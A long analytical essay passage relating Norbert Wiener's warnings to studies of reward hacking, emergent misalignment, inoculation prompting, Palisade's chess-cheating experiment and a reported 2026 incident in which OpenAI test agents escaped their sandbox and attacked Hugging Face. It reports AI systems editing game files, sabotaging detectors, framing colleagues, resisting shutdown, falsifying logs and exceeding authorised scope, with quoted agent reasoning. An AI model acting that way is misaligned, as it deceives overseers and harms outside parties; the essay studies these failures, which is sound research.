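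The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from being moved by it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda points out that people know natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without feeling that they have misunderstood anything. Pinker himself supplies the premise for this reply a few pages earlier, when he dismisses the fear that clever machines would want to rule us. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine can also be smart enough to know what we want without wanting it. He could answer that interpreting intentions is part of carrying out any request, but this assumes that the machine's goal is to carry out requests, which is the point in dispute.

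The coding agents' behaviour supports one half of his argument. Today's models do interpret a speaker's intentions in context, and few of the failures in these studies look like elementary misunderstandings. GPT-5 could not have built an object equal to every string without seeing that the test was impossible to pass honestly. The evidence counts against the other half, because the models had the skill he expected to prevent literal-minded behaviour and still behaved that way.

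Pinker's point about testing is stronger. People did test these systems, and METR caught Sol cheating before anyone relied on the larger figure. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. Agents that game tests weaken Pinker's assumption that tests reveal what a machine will do.

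### Barnett and the older worry about wishes

Wiener's worry that nobody can state a wish completely lasted long after he raised it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, describes a machine called the Outcome Pump that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine throws her out of it. The machine also has a regret button, but it treats the button being pressed as the worst possible outcome, so a burning beam crushes the man before he can press it. Yudkowsky argues that people value so many things that no short wish is safe.

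In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thought language models had weakened this worry. He separated two problems that MIRI's researchers had described: writing down a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making a machine care about that function. He claimed that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and that it generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He concluded that its developers had come close to solving the first problem, which MIRI had presented as hard, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

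One of Barnett's examples is the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener also used. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI used the Disney version, with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, or at any task of the same kind.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting people's judgements. He argued that the complexity of our wishes matters because it makes them a small target for training, which has to get all of that detail into what the machine prefers, not just into what it predicts. Another critic compared Barnett's function to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is just as easy to program and solves nothing. Others objected that a person on the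 telephone would be slow and know little about the situation, whereas a language model can draw on its own knowledge at every step. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected machines to handle language so well so early.

Researchers already use language models to judge whether work is acceptable, so Barnett's proposal can be checked against the coding studies. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in agents' records, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the small LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One agent was instructed to stop relying on outdated settings, but it made the program prefer them because the altered test required it. It called this "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation. None of these agents had been trained against the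 judge, and Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that the judge would do worse if they had.

Barnett's main point still holds. A judge that catches half of the cheating in complicated software, working from ordinary descriptions of what people wanted, does far more than any formula Wiener or the early Yudkowsky could have written. His prediction about the cauldron is harder to assess. I would not expect a current agent to flood a room because nobody had mentioned the floor, and none of the studies here contains such a simple mistake. But an agent that slows the clock to make a program look fast has met the stated target without doing what people wanted, as the broom and the paw did. The evidence favours Barnett's view that machines can tell what people want, but also Yudkowsky's view that this is not enough.

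Yudkowsky's side should not claim too much from the coding studies either. One participant in the discussion asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not hold them, and the studies give no general answer. GPT-5 cheated in 1% of cases under one prompt and 92% under another, which does not look like a stable preference for either serving the user or getting a high score.

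### Vague ideas

Wiener wrote in 1964 that computers faced with vague ideas were "very nearly incapable of programming themselves". He said that poems, novels and paintings were full of material that a computer would have to reject as formless. That was fair at the time, but coding agents now routinely program from vague ideas. A typical SWE-bench task asks an agent to repair astronomy software whose error message names the wrong item. The agent has to find the relevant files and decide what to change. The models in *ImpossibleBench* passed 83% of such tasks on average when they could see the original, unaltered tests and submit repeatedly. Some of those passes involved cheating, so the pass rate without cheating is lower, but most of this work would have been impossible for a machine that needed a complete definition.

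A coding agent fills in steps that nobody wrote down, so its designers don't have to foresee every step, although Wiener concluded that they would. GPT-5.6 Sol also filled in some of the steps of its cheating this way, a use of vagueness that Wiener did not consider. But he also warned in 1964 that a machine built to pursue goals "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless its designers make it do so. That warning does not depend on the machine being stupid, and it applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's search for the hidden tests.

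## When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Training changes the system itself, whereas the monkey's paw stays the same after granting £200 through a son's death. When a coding agent earns a reward by tricking a test, the training procedure adjusts the same parameters that determine what medical advice the model gives and whether it tells users the truth. A gap in the criterion for one task could therefore affect how the model behaves in others.

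In early 2025, Betley and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave dangerous advice and expressed extreme views in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. But the researchers had chosen the bad examples on purpose, whereas models often learn reward hacking without anyone intending it.

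### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The tasks came from Anthropic's training environments.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) first made sure that the model knew how to cheat. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits. In the other, they trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits as facts about the world. The paper lists three exploits: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, as GPT-5's code did in *ImpossibleBench*, quit early with the code that signals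 success, or add a file that changes how the testing software reports results.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing the tests. At about the point when it learned to use the exploits, its misalignment scores rose on all of the researchers' evaluations. These checked whether the model would, for example, hide its aims from its developers, cooperate with people who wanted to do harm, or frame a colleague. In one evaluation, the model worked on software meant to detect reward hacking and tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. The coding tasks had never rewarded any of this behaviour. According to Golechha and colleagues, the synthetic documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, so the model apparently had to learn to use the exploits, not just learn about them.

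MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned behaviour disappeared from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A model that had misbehaved in 20% of such tests might still do so in 14%. This can happen for the same reason as with the CoinRun agent. If the training consists of conversations, a model that behaves well everywhere earns the same reward as one that behaves well only in conversation. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts worked better.

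Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary data can also hide the problem in other ways. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. With a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the figure was 25%. They also trained a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. This worked much better, but the rate with the coding prompt was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who didn't know what the bad examples looked like would be unlikely to guess which prompt to try.

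### Cheating at harmless tasks

Taylor and colleagues had already tested much milder cheating in *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), which helps show whether the sinister behaviour in Anthropic's experiment came from serious software work. They collected over a thousand examples of short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the answer exploits a weakness in the grading. If a grader counts certain keywords, for example, the answer might repeat them even where they make little sense. They then trained models to imitate these examples, so the models did not have to discover the tricks themselves.

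The models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of Qwen3) went on to cheat at new tasks. They preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that was easy to satisfy. Some models also changed in ways unrelated to grading. GPT-4.1 gave users harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although nothing in the examples was harmful.

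*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on these examples with GPT-4.1 and also found broad misalignment. Training on a control set of similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect, so further training on short tasks was not enough to cause it.

It may take very few examples to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models have to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, but they can also edit the program that checks their answer. They learned to cheat when 1% of the examples they imitated contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, the cheating returned, grew stronger and spread to other kinds of task. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a little unnoticed cheating could get into the data this way.

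How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes "djinn", a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS models got better at others whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models improved only when asked.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic did not release its model or its training environments, so outsiders could not check whether its result was specific to them. Golechha and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with models and software that anyone can use. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, on programming contest problems with the same three exploits.

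When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat in most of the settings tried, even though it also told them not to. When only synthetic documents described the exploits, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models did not. Broader misalignment was much less consistent. These are the rates for the Olmo models trained on the documents, measured after they had learned to cheat:

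| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Two sets of questions | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 2.5% and 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 3.5% and 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 2.1% and 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 2.7% and 1.5% | 5.7% |

The averages imply that the rates on the remaining two tests were about zero. In the first row, one test accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points that make up the average. This looks more like a model that behaves badly in a particular situation than one that has turned bad in general. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers repeated its training with the exploits disabled, so cheating may not explain all of its increase in misalignment.

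Unlike in Anthropic's study, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score of the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning took place. For these models, training on documents about cheating had some of the effect that Anthropic attributed to learning to cheat. Golechha and colleagues did not mix ordinary text with the documents, which may have strengthened their effect. They also used a stricter judge than the original study, because the original judge had marked confused or meaningless answers from small models as misaligned.

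In a further experiment, Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model had no hints or documents, and learned by themselves the many different exploits that their training tasks required. They then cheated more often on tasks they had not seen, especially other coding tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when trained to imitate insecure code.

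Together these results suggest that Anthropic's finding is real but depends on conditions that nobody has identified. The documents and hints may matter because they present several tricks as examples of one thing, reward hacking, which the model has already read about in other contexts. A model that finds the tricks one at a time may only learn a collection of useful techniques. The documents aren't essential, however, because Anthropic also saw the effect when it used hints instead. The experiments also differed in the kinds of exploit, the model and the details of the training, and only a handful of model families have had a comparable test.

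### Giving the model permission

*Inoculation prompting* aims to reduce the wider misalignment without stopping the cheating. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to exploit them, but Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

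Inoculation prompting reverses Wiener's advice to make the criterion match the purpose. Developers leave the faulty criterion alone and change the instructions to match it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by storing its answer. Their most explicit prompts asked for code that would work on the provided test and fail on everything else. When tested without that instruction, the trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. With two of the four training prompts they tried, it even did better than before training, although every example it had imitated was a cheat. It had presumably learned how to lay out a program and follow instructions.

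A simplified calculation shows why the wording of the request could matter so much. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, one honest and one cheating, and gives the cheating answer with probability *p*. When it is trained to imitate the cheating answer, each step changes its log-odds of cheating, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in proportion to

1 − *p*

The more the example surprises the model, the more the training changes it. Now suppose training continues until the model cheats 99% of the time:

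| Training prompt | Cheating before training | Size of the first step | Total change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary request | 1% | 0.99 | 9.2 |
| request to cheat | 90% | 0.10 | 2.4 |

The second model needs only about a quarter of the change, because the instruction already accounts for most of its training data. Tan and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation, and their experiments with harmless traits support it. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model had only the capitals left to learn, so it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

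Wichers and colleagues found, as this account predicts, that the more an instruction made the untrained model misbehave, the better it usually protected the model. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their comparisons. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped stop a model from learning to flatter users, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

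Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the paper, notes that Anthropic could use a general statement that cheating was allowed because its model was producing its own answers during reinforcement learning. When a model imitates existing examples, the best instructions describe the particular trick. Developers then have to know in advance how the model will cheat, so Wiener's objection to failsafe devices applies here too.

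### What the model learns about itself

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the effect to the text a model learns from before any of this training, in which people who rig tests also tend to lie and break other rules. A model that learns to rig tests may therefore become more like that sort of character in other ways too. Permission breaks the connection, because using an exploit that one's employer has approved is not dishonest. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project that tested the technique gave a slightly different account. He had expected it to work by keeping the model obedient, but came to think it works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

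The best evidence for these explanations comes from cases where the behaviour stays the same and only its meaning changes. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction to be "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, while an instruction that looked similar to an effective one but did not mention the fault did not.

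The researchers also tested whether a model would use an association they had just taught it. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. Only after that did "You are Bob" work as an inoculation against learning Spanish. A second invented assistant, Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave a weaker result. The instruction evidently draws on what the model has already learned about a character, though not reliably.

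Another result is harder to explain. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are not dishonest, but the model became somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. As before, telling the model during training that it was evil reduced the problem. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets these examples as showing ill intent. That is possible, but if even a taste for bad recorder playing can count as ill intent, the explanation could account for almost any result. The model may instead learn that it is not the usual assistant, and so lose some of that role's good habits.

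Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a rival account, in which a model that cheats in training learns to target whoever or whatever judges it and looks for the easiest way to satisfy that judge on any task. This explains why models that learn to cheat at poems also cheat elsewhere and prefer ignorant graders. It explains less well why a model would give users harmful advice when nobody is scoring it. The experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS fits this account better than the account about character, since those models cheated where they had something to gain and otherwise behaved much as before. But even then they often gave up after one attempt, which is not what one would expect from models determined to get reward.

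Researchers also dispute how much inoculation prompting achieves. If every training example carries the same instruction, a model may learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that even arbitrary fixed prompts can have this effect. Part of the apparent benefit would then come from testing the model without that prompt. *Countdown-Code* reports that two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated in nearly every training task and almost never afterwards, and concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt.

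Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked their name in the format used for the facts, but without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it. When the instruction was present, the rate for the models trained with it was close to 100%. Some even responded this way to an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character, so the trigger was partly the shared wording. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the instruction simply explains the behaviour away.

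But the cue does not fully explain these results. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. Dubiński and colleagues also found fewer hidden triggers when training was closer to Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the rate of misalignment under the training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped in another model. The team did not test reinforcement learning itself.

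Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompts on the smaller Olmo model, with unclear results. The model learned to cheat soonest when asked to and latest when told not to, as one would expect. But the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague came from runs with inoculation prompts. There was only one run for each instruction, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it is not the clear success that Anthropic reported. Stopping a bad behaviour also doesn't ensure that a model learns a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that when a user stated something false, models trained this way rarely both corrected the user and gave the right answer.

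### Wiener's different machine

Wiener expected learning to alter a machine. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that a game-playing machine that revises its weights will "continually transform itself into a different machine", depending on the games it has played. A machine with fixed weights has what he called a "rigid chess personality", so a trick that has beaten it once will always beat it. A learning machine picks up part of its playing personality from its opponents and may develop habits its designer did not foresee.

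This comes close to the explanation in terms of character, because in both the machine's history, and not just its instructions, determines what it becomes. Anthropic's model in effect had a faulty test as its opponent, and it became the kind of player that beats faulty tests. Wiener's emphasis on the record of play also helps show something the monkey's paw obscures, that the harm from a badly chosen criterion can continue after someone corrects it, because the model keeps what it learned before the correction.

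But Wiener's game-playing machine changes only as a player. Its weights for mobility and command of the board have no use outside the game, so learning a devious opening could not make it less truthful about anything else. Each change is also supposed to make it better at winning. By contrast, Anthropic's model changed in ways its criterion did not reward, since sabotaging a detector did not help it pass coding tests. Wiener's later theory, in which a learning machine sacrifices everything to its criterion, gives no reason to expect such changes.

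Wiener's chess machine of 1954, which may drift into a different task unless its rules are constraints, is a better match for the outcome. Closing the three exploits would have been such a constraint for Anthropic's model, and when the researchers prevented the cheating, the broader misalignment did not appear either. Wiener would have recommended closing the exploits to keep the model on its task, but he had no reason to think that this would also prevent misalignment in its other behaviour.

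## Winning by breaking the rules: chess in 2025 and the Hugging Face attack of 2026

The game-playing machine Wiener described in 1964 tries to win "according to the rules". The chess machine he described in 1954 may turn to a different task unless its designers build in the rules as constraints. The behaviour of coding agents that edited tests despite instructions not to already supports the 1954 description. Two other cases also test it. In one, language models played chess. In the other, AI agents broke into another company's servers despite written limits on what they could attack.

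### Chess against an engine too strong to beat

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, had seven language models play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. Time (2025) reported the results shortly before Palisade published its study that February. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, the models always played black, so Stockfish also had the small advantage of moving first.

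Schneier (2025) reproduces the main figures. Between 10 January and 13 February, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. The other five (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one of them, it gave itself a winning position by changing the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and Stockfish resigned.

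Before doing so, o1-preview wrote that it had been asked to beat a strong opponent, but "not necessarily to win fairly". This is very close to Wiener's idea of a literal-minded machine, except that o1-preview brought up fairness itself, then disregarded it because the request had not mentioned it. In the monkey's paw story, the wish is granted without regard for the son because nobody mentioned him.

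About one in six attempts to cheat succeeded. An honest game against Stockfish offered almost no chance of winning, so a player who cared only about the result would have done better by cheating. The boat in CoastRunners was in a similar position, but OpenAI had trained it on its score, while Palisade only asked o1-preview to win. Whatever made o1-preview cheat must have come from its earlier training, the prompt or both.

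One objection is that the experiment invited cheating. The model was told to win against an opponent described as powerful, and it could change the game's files. A person told to win a hopeless game on a computer they could tamper with might well think it was a hacking puzzle. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that people questioned the conclusions almost as soon as *Time* published them. The Decoder reports that the researchers themselves thought the word "powerful" had been enough to make o1-preview cheat.

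The objection weakens Palisade's conclusion that reasoning models "will often hack the benchmark by default". Without hints, only two of the seven models tried to cheat, one of them in about a ninth of its games. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the other five models didn't respond to it by trying to cheat. They weren't necessarily respecting the rules either, since some models never worked out how to cheat.

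*Time* contrasted the models with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by playing by the rules. The comparison is a little unfair, because Deep Blue's designers built it to choose only among legal moves. Nothing stopped the language models from editing the file that stored the position, so for them the rules were at most a preference. A reader of Wiener's 1954 passage could correctly predict which of these machines would stay within the rules.

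Wiener's account is less accurate about how a machine would leave its assigned task. He described a machine that changes as it learns and ends up doing a totally different task. In Palisade's experiment, o1-preview did switch from playing chess to editing a file, but it did so in order to win. Wiener expected that a learning machine would hold to its criterion and also that it might drift into another task. These expectations had seemed to conflict, but here the model changed tasks because it held to its criterion.

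### How agents under test came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, a technical report. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Statements in this section about what the agents believed or wanted summarise that reasoning.

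The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit security flaws. Each task names a flaw in some software, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. The instructions said agents should use only the named flaw and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

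Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

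On 8 July, agents discovered they could leave notes for each other in a shared service for installing software. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags as well. They spent days looking for a way to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

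Another agent had noticed that a restricted dataset on Hugging Face might contain something useful. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. The next day agents got into the company's production servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of those servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

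About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had spoiled METR's measurement in June.

### Answers or the scorer

Both reports describe cheating, but they disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour:

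| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| seeing what was there | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| getting its target program reset | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the labelling model chose one main reason for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete but has some basis. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the circumstances better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their task was impossible. If the agents were right, there was no legitimate solution to steal, and they could already calculate the flag.

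Keeping the answers secret removes much of the incentive for agents that are looking for answers, but agents trying to understand whoever is judging them could target any system that might hold a clue, even one unrelated to the test. Some agents attacked Hugging Face to look for part of the scorer, which was always unlikely to be there.

The reports also conflict over whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones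 it gave the investigators. However, Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer reading transcripts would have used the same kind of records they were given.

Neither report is fully independent. OpenAI was describing its own failure, and it is the only source on how the behaviour developed in training, which the outside investigation did not cover. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the text, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The table's figures are therefore rough, and the gap between 97 and 89 means very little.

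### Whether this was specification gaming

OpenAI calls the episode reward hacking. The term fits the agents' aim, which was to get a passing score without doing the task. But specification gaming means satisfying the stated criterion, and the attack did not satisfy any criterion. The agents could have met OpenAI's actual criterion on the first night by submitting the flags they had calculated. They attacked Hugging Face to meet a stricter criterion that they had wrongly inferred.

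That stricter criterion was also closer to what OpenAI wanted, because OpenAI would have checked how an agent got the flag as well as whether it had one. Wiener advised people to make the criterion match the purpose. The agents thought OpenAI had done roughly that, so they tried to fake the evidence. If they had known how crude the real test was, most of them might have submitted a flag and stopped, and Hugging Face might have been left alone. A better criterion can therefore lead a determined cheat to do more damage, unless the cheat cannot reach the evidence the judge relies on.

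Pursuing a score also does not explain everything the agents did. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One still had a large budget for further work when the others urged it to end its run as an experiment. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already ruined its chances by seeing the calculated flag, so it had less to lose. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task seemed too great.

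OpenAI says the models cooperated because it had trained them to work together through an official tool, and that they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. Cooperation had been useful in training, but here the agents were supposed to work alone. The CoinRun agent similarly kept running to the right even after the coin had moved.

The readiness to go outside the task's boundaries also seems to have come from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found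 that this kind of behaviour had become more common as training went on.

Both training tasks are ordinary cases of specification gaming, since the agent met the criterion by a method that defeated its purpose. The rewards probably strengthened a general habit of searching outside the task whenever the agent got stuck. The impossible tasks of July then triggered that habit often, even though it no longer earned any reward. OpenAI has published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the faulty rewards, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It does fit the finding that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

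On this account, a gap in the criterion indirectly caused the attack. Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking showed a similar pattern, though the later behaviour there, such as framing a colleague, had little to do with the original cheating. At OpenAI, the later behaviour was a larger version of what training had rewarded.

The damage to Hugging Face resembles the son's death in Jacobs's story, because no criterion took it into account. There was also no sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI had told its agents what they were allowed to exploit, while the father in the story never said that his son should live. One agent restated the limit correctly: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

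### Rules in words and rules in software

The limit on what the agents could attack was a preference in Wiener's sense, because nothing but words enforced it. Wijk and colleagues looked for cases in which the limit made a difference and found a few. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

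More often the agents noticed the limit and carried on. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

In the coding experiments, agents generally stayed within limits that the software enforced, as Wiener's claim about rules predicts. The July attack is evidence against that part of the claim. OpenAI had designed the sandbox to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got past both restrictions, partly by finding previously unknown flaws. Defending the claim by saying that the software must have allowed whatever the agents managed to do would make it empty, because that is true of every program.

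Wiener's distinction assumes that designers know which features they have fixed. Samuel knew, because his checkers program could change only the weights he had left adjustable. A sandbox is much larger and more complex, and it holds only if none of its parts has a flaw that the agent inside can find. OpenAI was using this one to hold agents while it measured how good they were at finding flaws. A constraint on such a system is better understood as an estimate of what the system can't yet do, and that estimate may be wrong for the next model.

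Preferences may also be more useful than the events of July suggest. OpenAI later tested how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym if it worked with the instructions and agent software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than a hundred, with no change to the model itself. This is consistent with *ImpossibleBench*, in which GPT-5 responded sharply to a stricter prompt.

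But a low rate may not be enough when many agents share what they find. Tens of thousands of agents were running in July. If there had been 7 attackers instead of 700, they might never have come into contact. Still, a single agent found both the login credentials and the first way to get secret data out of the servers, and hundreds of others then copied or extended its work.

### Stopping the broom

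Wiener feared that people would recognise a fast machine's mistake only when it was too late to correct it. OpenAI published times for most of the important events, so the July attack is a good test of this. All times here are in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| about 26 May | a team at OpenAI sees an agent using an early message board, and forbidden internet access |
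| 27 June | an alert leads staff to a message board; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | the agents' traffic brings down the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | agents create a new board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | agents obtain the first secret data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
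| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | an alert at OpenAI points to an intrusion into its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

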